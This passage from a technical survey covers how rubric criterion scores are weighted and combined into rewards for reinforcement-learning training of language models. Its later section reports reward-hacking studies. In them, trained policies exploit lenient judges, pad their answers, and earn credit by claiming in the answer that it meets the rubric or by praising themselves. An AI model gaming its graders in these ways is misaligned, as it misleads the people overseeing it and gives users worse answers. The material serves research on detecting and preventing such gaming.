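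The choice of judge can affect accuracy far more than the choice of weights. On JudgeBench, equal weights gave 58.9% accuracy with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 80.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Pairwise weights added about two percentage points with the first judge and about three with the second.

Yang and colleagues also trained three small Qwen models with GRPO, using the same rubrics with different weights. They measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, correcting for answer length.

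| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Pairwise weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

These gains of 2.7 to 4.5 points over equal weights suggest that better weights can help in training. But GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the trained models' answers, so the models may have learned to meet the criteria that GPT-4.1 weights heavily, which aren't necessarily the ones people value.

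### Changing the weights but not the verdicts

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found almost no benefit from changing the weights. They arranged expert-written criteria from RubricBench in a tree, with related criteria on the same branch, and combined the same verdicts in four ways. The flat version weighted each criterion based on an importance score from 1 to 5, while the tree version combined scores branch by branch. They tried each version with and without the overlap method.

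| Combination | Accuracy, DeepSeek judge | Accuracy, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Tree | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Flat with overlap method | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Tree with overlap method | 72.5% | 71.3% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Qian and colleagues' flat version uses importance scores, so their comparison doesn't show how much those scores improve on equal weights. Yang and colleagues likewise found only a 0.2-point difference on RubricBench between direct weights and the overlap method. Qian and colleagues didn't test gates, products or other formulas for interactions, so their conclusion that sophisticated aggregation adds little applies only to ways of averaging.

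Errors in the verdicts may hide the effect of better weights, because a more accurate formula for combining verdicts can't help much when many of them are wrong. Qian and colleagues edited correct responses so that each violated exactly one criterion, then asked judges to check all the criteria separately. The DeepSeek judge identified the violated criterion and no others in 27% of cases, and the Llama judge in 34%.

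### Learned combinations

Researchers can also learn the formula from people's overall ratings. *LLM-Rubric* (2024), an early system by Helia Hashemi and colleagues, calibrated a model's answers to several rubric questions against human judgments. *HD-Eval* (2024) broke quality into a hierarchy of criteria and trained a regression model to predict experts' scores from the criterion scores. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark for e-commerce writing, fits separate weights for each kind of task to people's choices between responses, but still adds up the weighted scores.

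A learned formula can beat a simple average even if the criteria don't interact. It may have better weights, or it may give more weight to going from 1 to 2 on a criterion than to going from 4 to 5. An additive formula can do both. Testing for interactions therefore requires comparing a learned additive formula with a learned formula that also allows interactions.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos et al., 2025) made this comparison with ten judges, each scoring a different quality such as truthfulness or clarity. The table shows how much of the variation in overall ratings each formula explained.

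| Formula | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Average of the ten scores | 49.8% |
| Linear regression | 54.4% |
| Sum with a learned curve for each score | 57.5% |
| Neural network, which can learn interactions | 57.8% |

Allowing interactions added only 0.3 points. In this test, each overall rating came from one of 14 simulated people, such as a child, a professor or a chief executive. When Sprejer and colleagues averaged all 14 ratings for each response, the additive formula did slightly better than the network (69.5% to 69.0%). But the simulated people were language models following short descriptions, so the result may reflect how those models rate responses. With only 2,000 examples, the network may also have missed interactions that matter in a few responses, such as a veto for dangerous advice.

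Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, used ratings from real people. Their method assumes only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. It allows any thresholds and interactions consistent with this assumption, and a penalty keeps the formula close to a weighted sum unless the data support a different form. On Tripadvisor hotel reviews, it predicted overall ratings better than linear regression in every dataset. It removed up to 69% of the error that a better formula could eliminate, but this gain was modest compared with the random variation in the ratings.

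The hotel results are evidence against a straight weighted sum of star ratings. They don't show whether the sum falls short because criteria interact or because the steps on a single criterion are unequal, since Kitch and Shah's method can learn both and linear regression can learn neither. Kitch and Shah also prove that for some preferences, the best weighted sum predicts about as badly as guessing, even if it includes curves and certain interactions. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often real evaluators have such preferences. Kitch and Shah's own rule excludes the physician's view of lifestyle advice, because meeting that criterion sometimes lowers the value of a response.

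*ExecRubrics* allows more complicated logic by turning each criterion into a short computer program. For a patient allergic to penicillin, a program can reward other antibiotics and penalize recommending amoxicillin without a warning. The best programs chose the preferred response in 75% of pairs on HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, compared with 62% for a judge using the written criteria. But the programs replaced the judge as well as the written criteria, and the method still added up their scores, so the improvement doesn't show whether the added logic helped.

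Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CSPF*, illustrate a similar difficulty with reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score responses. The average score from three such models predicted 56.5% of people's choices on the LM-Arena dataset, while a learned layer combining the models' internal signals predicted 68.0%. But a single reward model with a similar layer trained on the same data reached 66.8%, so most of the gain came from the additional training.

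### Accuracy and the training reward

Preference accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it is the same whether the chest-tightness rubric assigns 13 points or 100 to the emergency call. However, the two versions produce very different GRPO updates.

Accuracy also depends on which responses are in the test. The weights of 100, 6, 1 and −4 mislead training once every response urges the call. Yet the response that scores higher under them is the one the physician prefers in 92% of all pairs, excluding one tie. The figure falls to 67% among pairs in which both responses urge the call.

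High accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore not enough to justify training on a rubric, though low accuracy is a good reason to reject it. A more demanding test would check preferential independence by giving people the same choice twice, once with the emergency call in both responses and once with it in neither. Qian and colleagues' method of editing a response to change only chosen criteria could supply such pairs.

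## Measurements of the weight each criterion actually carries in training

A rubric can rank every pair of responses as people do and still train a policy with priorities that the rubric's writer did not choose. A criterion's influence on training depends on its written weight, how the judge scores it, how many of the sampled responses meet it, and how GRPO rescales the totals.

### Unequal judge scores

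Some judges give each criterion a continuous score instead of a true-or-false verdict. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* uses the log probability that the judge answers "Yes" when asked whether the response meets the criterion, minus the log probability that it answers "No". These scores spread over a wider range for a criterion the judge is confident about than for one it is hesitant about.

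A criterion's reward gain, Δ, is the judge's average score on responses that meet the criterion minus the average score on responses that fail it. If the criterion's written weight is *w*, meeting it raises the total by *w*Δ on average, so *w*Δ is its effective weight.

Yes-or-no verdicts have unequal gains too, because judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge passes 95% of responses that urge an emergency call and 5% of those that don't, a gain of 0.9. Suppose it also passes 90% of responses that explain causes properly and 60% of those that don't, a gain of 0.3. Written weights of 10 and 5 then act as weights of 9 and 1.5, so urging the call counts six times as much as explaining causes, instead of twice. On PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every criterion, yes-or-no verdicts from the small model Mistral-7B had an average gain of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.37.

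Correcting the scores so that every criterion averages 0 on failing responses and 1 on successful ones made rankings less accurate in two tests. The correction subtracts each criterion's average score on failing responses and divides by its gain. Both tests used the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. With Mistral-7B's continuous scores, the share of groups of responses ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. With a larger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, on a second dataset, it fell from 36.99% to 21.95%.

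To explain this, they split the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts. With *K* equally weighted criteria,

$$R_i-R_j=\underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta(S_i-S_j)}{K}}_{B}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})}_{G}+E$$

Here *S* is the number of criteria a response meets, *Y* is 1 for each criterion it meets and 0 otherwise, and Δ̄ is the average gain. *B* is what the difference would be if all gains were equal, and *G* corrects for the unequal gains. *E* contains the remaining variation in the judge's scores, which is how far each score lies from the judge's usual score for a response that meets or fails that criterion.

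Suppose three criteria have gains of 22, 8 and 6. One response meets the second and third, and the other meets only the first. The average gain is 12, so *B* is 4, but *G* is −6.7, and the response that meets fewer criteria scores higher. In the PointRubric data, Mistral-7B's scores correctly ranked 99.00% of pairs in which *G* favored the response that met more criteria and 86.44% of pairs in which *G* favored the response that met fewer.

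Equalizing the gains removes *G* but can enlarge *E*. If the judge's scores typically vary by 3 on two criteria with gains of 20 and 2, dividing by the gains reduces the variation to 0.15 and 1.5. On the second criterion, the variation is larger than the difference between meeting and failing the criterion. A small gain can mean that the judge has trouble telling whether responses meet the criterion. In that case, the unequal gains were useful because they gave its unreliable scores less influence.

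The researchers propose limiting extreme scores instead. Their method, Dual-Center Clipping, pools a group's scores on all criteria, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and finds the median of each. It then moves any score outside the range between the medians to the nearer median, so a single very high score can no longer outweigh several moderate ones. This raised one accuracy figure from 75.30% to 77.22% and the other from 36.99% to 42.12%. Limiting only the high scores ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, almost as many as the 1,007 for the full method.

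The researchers assume additivity when they define the true ranking by the number of criteria each response meets. These accuracy figures therefore measure how closely a judge's scores reproduce an equally weighted sum, whether or not that sum represents anyone's values. In a training experiment, the researchers avoid this circularity by using a separate model to rate the results. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on WritingBench before training, 45.8 after training with the original scores and 52.2 after training with clipped ones, averaged over three runs.

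In one comparison, the true ranking used written weights of 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. Using the same weights in the reward, rather than equal weights, improved accuracy in four of ten settings and reduced it in four others. Most of the differences were under one percentage point.

### Criteria with the same verdict for every response

When every response in a group meets a criterion, GRPO cancels that criterion's contribution to the reward by subtracting the group mean. A criterion's influence on one update can be measured as the sum of the advantages of the responses that meet it, divided by the size of the group. The result is positive if the update favors those responses and zero if the criterion has no influence.

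Take the chest-tightness rubric with its original weights and three groups of eight responses, from different stages of training:

- Early: one response only urges the call. The other seven omit it and cover every combination of one or more of the other criteria.
- Middle: one response meets no criteria, one meets all four, and the other six each meet a different pair.
- Late: all eight urge the call and cover every combination of the other three criteria.

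| Criterion | Written weight | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges the call | 10 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Explains causes | 5 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Lists questions | 4 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Suggests lifestyle changes | 3 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The influences have the same ratios as the written weights only in the middle group. In the early group, only one response urges the call, so training favors explaining causes more strongly than urging the call, even though urging the call has twice the weight.

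The criterion's lack of influence in the late group does little harm by itself, because the policy already urges the call and a response that stopped doing so would lose 10 points relative to the others. But the criterion also has no influence when no response in the group urges the call, and raising its weight from 10 to 100 then changes nothing. If the policy urges the call in 5% of its responses, no response does so in 66% of groups of eight, 44% of groups of 16, and 19% of groups of 32.

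*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzes this problem for tasks with a single right-or-wrong reward. The training method DAPO discards groups in which all rewards are equal and samples more. With a rubric, this filter would usually keep a group whose scores on one criterion are all equal, because the other criteria still make the totals differ.

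Many criteria receive the same verdict for every sampled response. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, sampled responses from two models to 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and a dataset of questions about images. Depending on the model and dataset, 17% to 26% of the criteria were met by every response, and another 20% to 33% were met by none. These criteria held 45% to 51% of the weight within their categories, such as completeness or accuracy. A criterion's written weight was essentially uncorrelated with how much its verdicts varied, and about half of the most heavily weighted criteria showed no variation. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reports that 52.3% to 80.5% of criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group.

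Tyagi and colleagues' remedy, POW3R, multiplies each written weight by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5. The factor is larger if responses to the same prompt differed more on that criterion earlier in training. POW3R also gives every category an equal share of the total. On HealthBench, three models trained this way scored 1.6 to 3.1 points higher than with the ordinary weighted sum. They scored only 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than with a method that just balanced the categories, so equal category shares account for some of the gain.

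POW3R also widened the spread of rewards within groups by 25% to 37% on average. However, GRPO divides by that spread, so widening it doesn't by itself change the advantages. Moving weight away from criteria whose scores don't vary within a group helps only if it also changes the ratios between the weights of the criteria whose scores do. POW3R therefore works by departing, during training, from the ratios the rubric's writer chose. Adjusting weights in this way can't teach a behavior that never appears in the group.

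### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight of a criterion if it is the only one that varies. Bay and Yearick give a formula for the strength of the update in that case. If *k* of *n* responses meet the criterion, the strength is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(n-k)}}{n}$$

Without the division, the strength is *w*σ². The table shows the strength with and without the division for groups of eight that differ on one criterion. The last two columns are in rubric points.

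| Responses that meet it | GRPO, either criterion | No division, lifestyle (3 points) | No division, call (10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.09 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.50 |

GRPO's division resembles Monat's local scales, on which a $200 difference in price filled the whole range from 0 to 10. Because GRPO divides every total in a group by the same number, it keeps the ratios between criteria within that group. The distortion arises between groups, where a prompt whose responses differ only in lifestyle advice can change the policy as much as one whose responses differ in whether they tell the user to go to hospital.

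Division also shifts training towards prompts on which the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Bay and Yearick calculated its effect for 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates. The share of the training signal from very easy and very hard problems rose from 13.9% to 24.7%.

Dr. GRPO, the method proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, does not divide by the standard deviation. The call then has 3.3 times as much influence as lifestyle advice when the splits are equal, as the rubric's writer intended. But the denominator of the rubric score, which has no effect in GRPO, now matters. The call contributes 10/22, or 0.45, to a score on the chest-tightness rubric. Listing urgent warning signs is also worth 10 points in the car-accident rubric, but it contributes only 0.04 because that rubric has 233 points. Using raw points would avoid this, but long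 rubrics would then tend to produce larger updates than short ones. Either way, weights have to be comparable across prompts, although rubric writers usually set them one prompt at a time.

### Normalizing each criterion separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, move the division to an earlier step. Their method normalizes each reward within the group, then applies the weights:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{z_{ik}-\operatorname{mean}(z_k)}{\operatorname{std}(z_k)}$$

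A final step rescales these sums across all the prompts in a batch. The main reason for using the method is that a reward that varies much more than another can dominate an ordinary sum, even when both have substantial weights. *Decomposer* (2026) gives this reason and applies the method to programs that represent music.

Normalizing each yes-or-no criterion separately gives extra credit for meeting a criterion that few responses meet. In the early chest-tightness group, GRPO gives its highest advantage to the response that meets the three lesser criteria, because it has 12 points and the response with only the call has 10. GDPO reverses the order, giving 14.5 to the response with the call and 8.2 to the other before the final rescaling. The physician would approve, but GDPO would also give extra credit for a trivial criterion if few responses met it. If one response in eight suggests lifestyle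 changes and half list questions, meeting the lifestyle criterion, which has a written weight of 3, adds 9.1, while meeting the questions criterion, which has a weight of 4, adds only 8.0.

Separate normalization thus puts each criterion on its own local scale and changes the ratios between criteria even within a group. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that responses with equal weighted sums can receive different advantages under this method, and treats this as a benefit because the update retains more information about each reward. But the different advantages are an error if the rubric's writer chose the weights so that certain combinations would be equally good.

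Liu and colleagues tested the method on a few broad rewards, not on long rubrics. They trained a small Qwen model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Leaving out the division preserves the written weights better in theory, but here the model never learned the format, which Liu and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

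Liu and colleagues also varied the weights in a mathematics task that rewarded correct answers and responses under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit, with either GRPO or GDPO. Cutting it to 0.25 made overlong responses clearly more common, but only in some tests. They attribute this to a policy's tendency to learn the easier reward first, whatever its weight. Giving the length reward only to correct responses prioritized correctness more reliably than changing the weight did.

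### Verdicts as evidence of a single quality

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* replaces the written points altogether. Its method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), adapts a technique from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from their answers to questions of varying difficulty. RRT assumes that each response has a single underlying quality *z*, and that the probability of meeting criterion *j* is

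$$P(\text{met})=\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty *b* is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination *a* determines how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small neural network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and new verdicts update the network during training. The reward is the most probable value of *z* given all the verdicts, starting from the assumption that quality is normally distributed around zero.

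Suppose three criteria have a discrimination of 1 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. Three responses that each meet two criteria get different rewards:

| Criteria met | Points with equal weights | RRT reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | 2 | 0.34 |
| Easy and hard | 2 | 0.37 |
| Medium and hard | 2 | 0.25 |

A good response should rarely fail an easy criterion, so failing one is strong evidence of low quality. The researchers prove that if their model is right and the criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of point values makes the best use of the verdicts at every level of quality.

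RRT was tested by training three models and measuring the percentage of criteria they met, averaged over four medical, scientific and general datasets. For Qwen3.5-4B, RRT scored 1.7 percentage points higher than GRPO with ordinary rubric points and 0.8 percentage points higher than POW3R. For the other two models, RRT scored 0.2 percentage points lower and 0.1 higher than ordinary GRPO. Each result comes from a single training run, so the evidence that RRT produces better models is weak.

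RRT's savings in judging are clearer. It can estimate which criteria would be most informative about the current responses and have the judge check only those. When the judge checked half of the criteria, Qwen3.5-4B's average score was within 0.1 points of its score under ordinary GRPO with all criteria checked. On the medical and science datasets, this cut the time per training step by 23.5% to 28.7% compared with full judging.

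RRT also assumes that a response's verdicts on different criteria are statistically independent once its quality is known. The fitted quality accounted for 72.8% to 85.3% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. Much of the remaining dependence was between criteria with similar wording, so RRT may count them as separate evidence even though they partly repeat each other.

These assumptions suit a rubric whose criteria are all signs of the same ability. For example, a response that shows a sound understanding of a physics problem will usually identify the right law, set up the equation and get the units right. The verdicts on these criteria then help to estimate how good the solution is, but the points assigned to a criterion may be a poor measure of how much its verdict contributes to that estimate.

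The chest-tightness rubric is different because the call matters for its consequences, not for what it indicates about the rest of the response. RRT doesn't use the physician's 10 points. If all four criteria have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, the response with only the call gets −0.47 and the response with the other three gets +0.47. Meeting another criterion also always raises the RRT reward, so the method can't penalize lifestyle advice for the harm it does when the call is missing.

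The researchers suggest estimating several qualities for rubrics with explicit trade-offs. For the chest-tightness rubric, these might be safety and completeness. But GRPO needs a single reward, so someone would still have to decide how to weigh safety against completeness.

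## Training runs in which rubric scores rise and answers get worse

A policy can raise its rubric score in at least three ways without giving better answers. In the chest-tightness case, the judge might wrongly accept "see a doctor if it gets worse" as urging an emergency call. The rubric might have no criterion against telling the user to call only after two pages of advice. Or the judge and the criteria might both be sound, but the sum still lets the three lesser criteria outweigh the one for urging the call.

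A rising score doesn't show whether the judge, the criteria or the weighted sum is at fault, so researchers change one thing at a time. They can find judge errors by having a better judge apply the same rubric to the same responses. They can find faults in the criteria or the sum by having a judge compare responses without the rubric, but this doesn't show which of the two is at fault.

### Credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet

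Anas Mahmoud and colleagues made both comparisons in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in four runs, two on medical prompts and two on scientific ones, using rubrics language models wrote. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the responses for evaluation only. On responses from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

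Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

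The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the judge. Suppose the judge makes 40 wrong new credits in every period. If the number of correct ones falls from 60 to 20 as real progress slows, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. But the scores show that the weak judge increasingly overrated the policy. In the medical run, the weak judge's score kept rising, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The policy's HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. When the strong judge was used in training, the HealthBench score ended at 0.316. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy less, but on this measure the policy was still better than before training. The exploitation rate rose similarly in larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

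Mahmoud and colleagues had a model explain 53,447 wrong credits and sorted the explanations into three groups:

- In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit for meeting part of a compound criterion. Most of these criteria required two things, and the response supplied one.
- In 35%, the judge treated something as stated when the response only implied it, or accepted a claim without the required reason.
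- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or anything on the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. One type shows a risk of merging criteria, because a judge may give full credit for "Gives the right drug at the right dose" when a response gets only the drug right.

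A policy can also earn credit by making claims about its own answer. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, then trained it on rubric scores. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75% of its science answers for mentions of the rubric or assurances about their own correctness, structure or length. One answer to a physics problem said it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it a perfect score. The researchers then told the same judge to regrade the flagged answers and give no credit for such claims alone. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, a drop due entirely to judge error, since the answers, criteria and weights were the same.

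Regrading lowered another policy's score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The first stage of training for this second policy used the larger model's feedback on that policy's own answers. The first policy may have learned to talk about rubrics by imitating answers written to satisfy a rubric.

### Adding a known bias to the judge

To test whether judge bias causes such failures, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bias of their own. Their testbed, CHERRL, computes the reward as

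$$R=\text{rubric score}+0.5\,b$$

where *b* is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the answer itself and a fixed layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on medical prompts and on instruction-following prompts, and also trained it without a bonus. In six of the eight runs with a bonus, the policy learned to exploit it, starting between steps 68 and 478. The table shows how these six policies scored on tests without the bonus.

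| Training | HealthBench, after medical training | IFBench, after instruction-following training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| No bonus | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Bonus for a warm closing phrase | 43.2 | Not exploited |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |
| Bonus for a fixed layout | Not exploited | 27.3 |

Every policy that exploited a bonus scored lower than one trained without a bonus, and four of the six policies did worse than the untrained model. Apart from chance differences between runs, only the bonus can explain this. The experiment therefore shows that judge bias can make a policy worse. But the bonus was worth half of a perfect rubric score, far more than a typical wrong verdict on one criterion, so the experiment does not measure how much harm the biases of ordinary judges do.

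The policy usually found a bonus sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. A judge's overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether answers will get worse, because it doesn't show whether the policy can find and repeat the errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Checking the Checkers* from 58 studies, mostly of tasks with checkable answers. In one study, reversing the rewards on a random 40% of questions lowered a model's final mathematics score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a model trained with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

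### Worse ratings under a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues' second comparison was between answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge and answers from the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

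| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Errors by the training judge can't explain this reversal, because the same panel produced both sets of preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics cover too little of what responses should avoid. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or particular formatting, held 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check for errors or forbid something held 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share they met of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

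A rubric can neglect a quality by leaving it out or by giving it too little weight. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found the second problem when they trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts. The total rubric score rose while scores on conciseness criteria fell steadily. The rubrics asked for short answers, but the policy could get a higher total score by adding material that improved other criteria at the expense of conciseness. A larger weight for conciseness might have prevented this.

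To cover qualities that have no criterion, Xia and colleagues added a score from a reward model trained on human preferences. They first removed the part of this score that the rubric scores could predict. They tested the policies on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to chat prompts. The average win rate late in training was 67.4% with the rubric alone, 77.1% with the preference score alone and 79.6% with both. The preference score seems to measure something the rubrics lack, but it also has an advantage on Arena-Hard because both reward overall appeal.

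*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* finds that summing the criterion scores contributes to the decline in answer quality, so missing criteria are only part of the explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison can't show how much the sum contributes, because a judge who works without the rubric uses neither its criteria nor its sum.

### Training on random parts of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether changing which criteria count at each training step makes rubrics harder to exploit. Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers on separate benchmarks. In ordinary training on medical prompts, without this change, the largest model's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing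 to 72%. On science prompts, the score from Sonnet fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then every science answer ran to the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Rubric Dropout removes a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step, but always keeps at least three. It scores all responses in a group on the same remaining criteria, since otherwise a response could score higher just because its criteria were easier. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600 for the largest model (8 billion parameters). "Overcredited" is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Sonnet rejected.

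| Criteria dropped | Medicine, Sonnet's score | Medicine, overcredited | Science, Sonnet's score | Science, overcredited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

The method is aimed at templates. Many rubrics contain a criterion such as "well organized", and a policy can satisfy it everywhere by opening each answer with a bulleted summary. Under dropout, this trick earns nothing on the steps that leave the criterion out. But real improvements also go unrewarded on some steps. If *d* is the difference between two responses' verdicts on a criterion, and each criterion has a probability *f* of being dropped, the difference *D* between their points satisfies

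$$\mathbb{E}[D]=(1-f)\sum_k w_kd_k\qquad \operatorname{Var}(D)=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2d_k^2$$

On average, dropout shrinks every lead by the same proportion, so any benefit must come from the noise. Suppose one response leads by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of ten criteria. With *f* = 0.5, both leads average 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and 1.6 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks more than that of broad improvements, but they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

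The same calculation shows why dropout does not correct wrong weights. We can apply dropout to the four responses from the first chest-tightness example by keeping the original weights and dropping one criterion at random.

| Criteria met | Advantage with the full rubric | Average advantage with one criterion dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Call only | −0.48 | −0.14 |
| Causes, questions, lifestyle | +0.29 | +0.04 |
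| Causes, lifestyle | −1.26 | −0.82 |
| Call, causes | +1.45 | +0.93 |

Training still favors the second response, which leaves the user at home, over the first. The gap between them narrows because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that changes with the dropped criterion. If the group contained only these two responses, the division would reverse the preference, because the first response scores higher whenever the dropped criterion is not the call. But these shifts depend on how the rubric divides its points, not on what the physician values. Dropout also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

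The measured gains are uncertain because almost every result comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, which the researchers trained twice with 50% dropout. Sonnet's scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so only one run showed a gain. The gains of 6 to 7 points in science are harder to attribute to chance. Xia and colleagues tested the method independently and found gains of 1.3 to 4.2 points on four benchmarks.

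Dropout hardly changed the best score a policy reached during training, so its main benefit was a slower decline afterwards. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science, better than the late averages with dropout. But a developer needs a signal that the training judge doesn't provide to find the peak, and Sonnet costs 20 times as much to run as that judge.

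Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that can be computed without a judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program measures how much less likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubrics' criteria. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score was highest.

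### Whether the rubric-free judges are right

The judges that preferred the untrained model have preferences of their own, and Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions encouraged some of them. Judges had to rate conciseness and relevance separately before giving an overall score, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The correctness scale allowed one or two errors for a rating of 5 and three or four for a rating of 3, regardless of length, so a longer answer could lose points even if the same share of its claims were true. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false was about the same (−0.01). Much of the fall in correctness may therefore come from length, although extra false claims can still harm a patient.

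The result also depends on the prompts. The same trained policy's overall rating fell by 1.02 on the original prompts but by only 0.24 on HealthBench prompts, where the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model in 57% of comparisons, excluding ties. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but those rubrics can't explain the smaller fall in ratings, because the policy never trained on them and the rubric-free judges never saw them.

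Judges can disagree completely about which model answers better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports how often each of two judge models, comparing answers without a rubric, preferred the untrained model's answers to those of a model trained on a weighted sum of rubric scores.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
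| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

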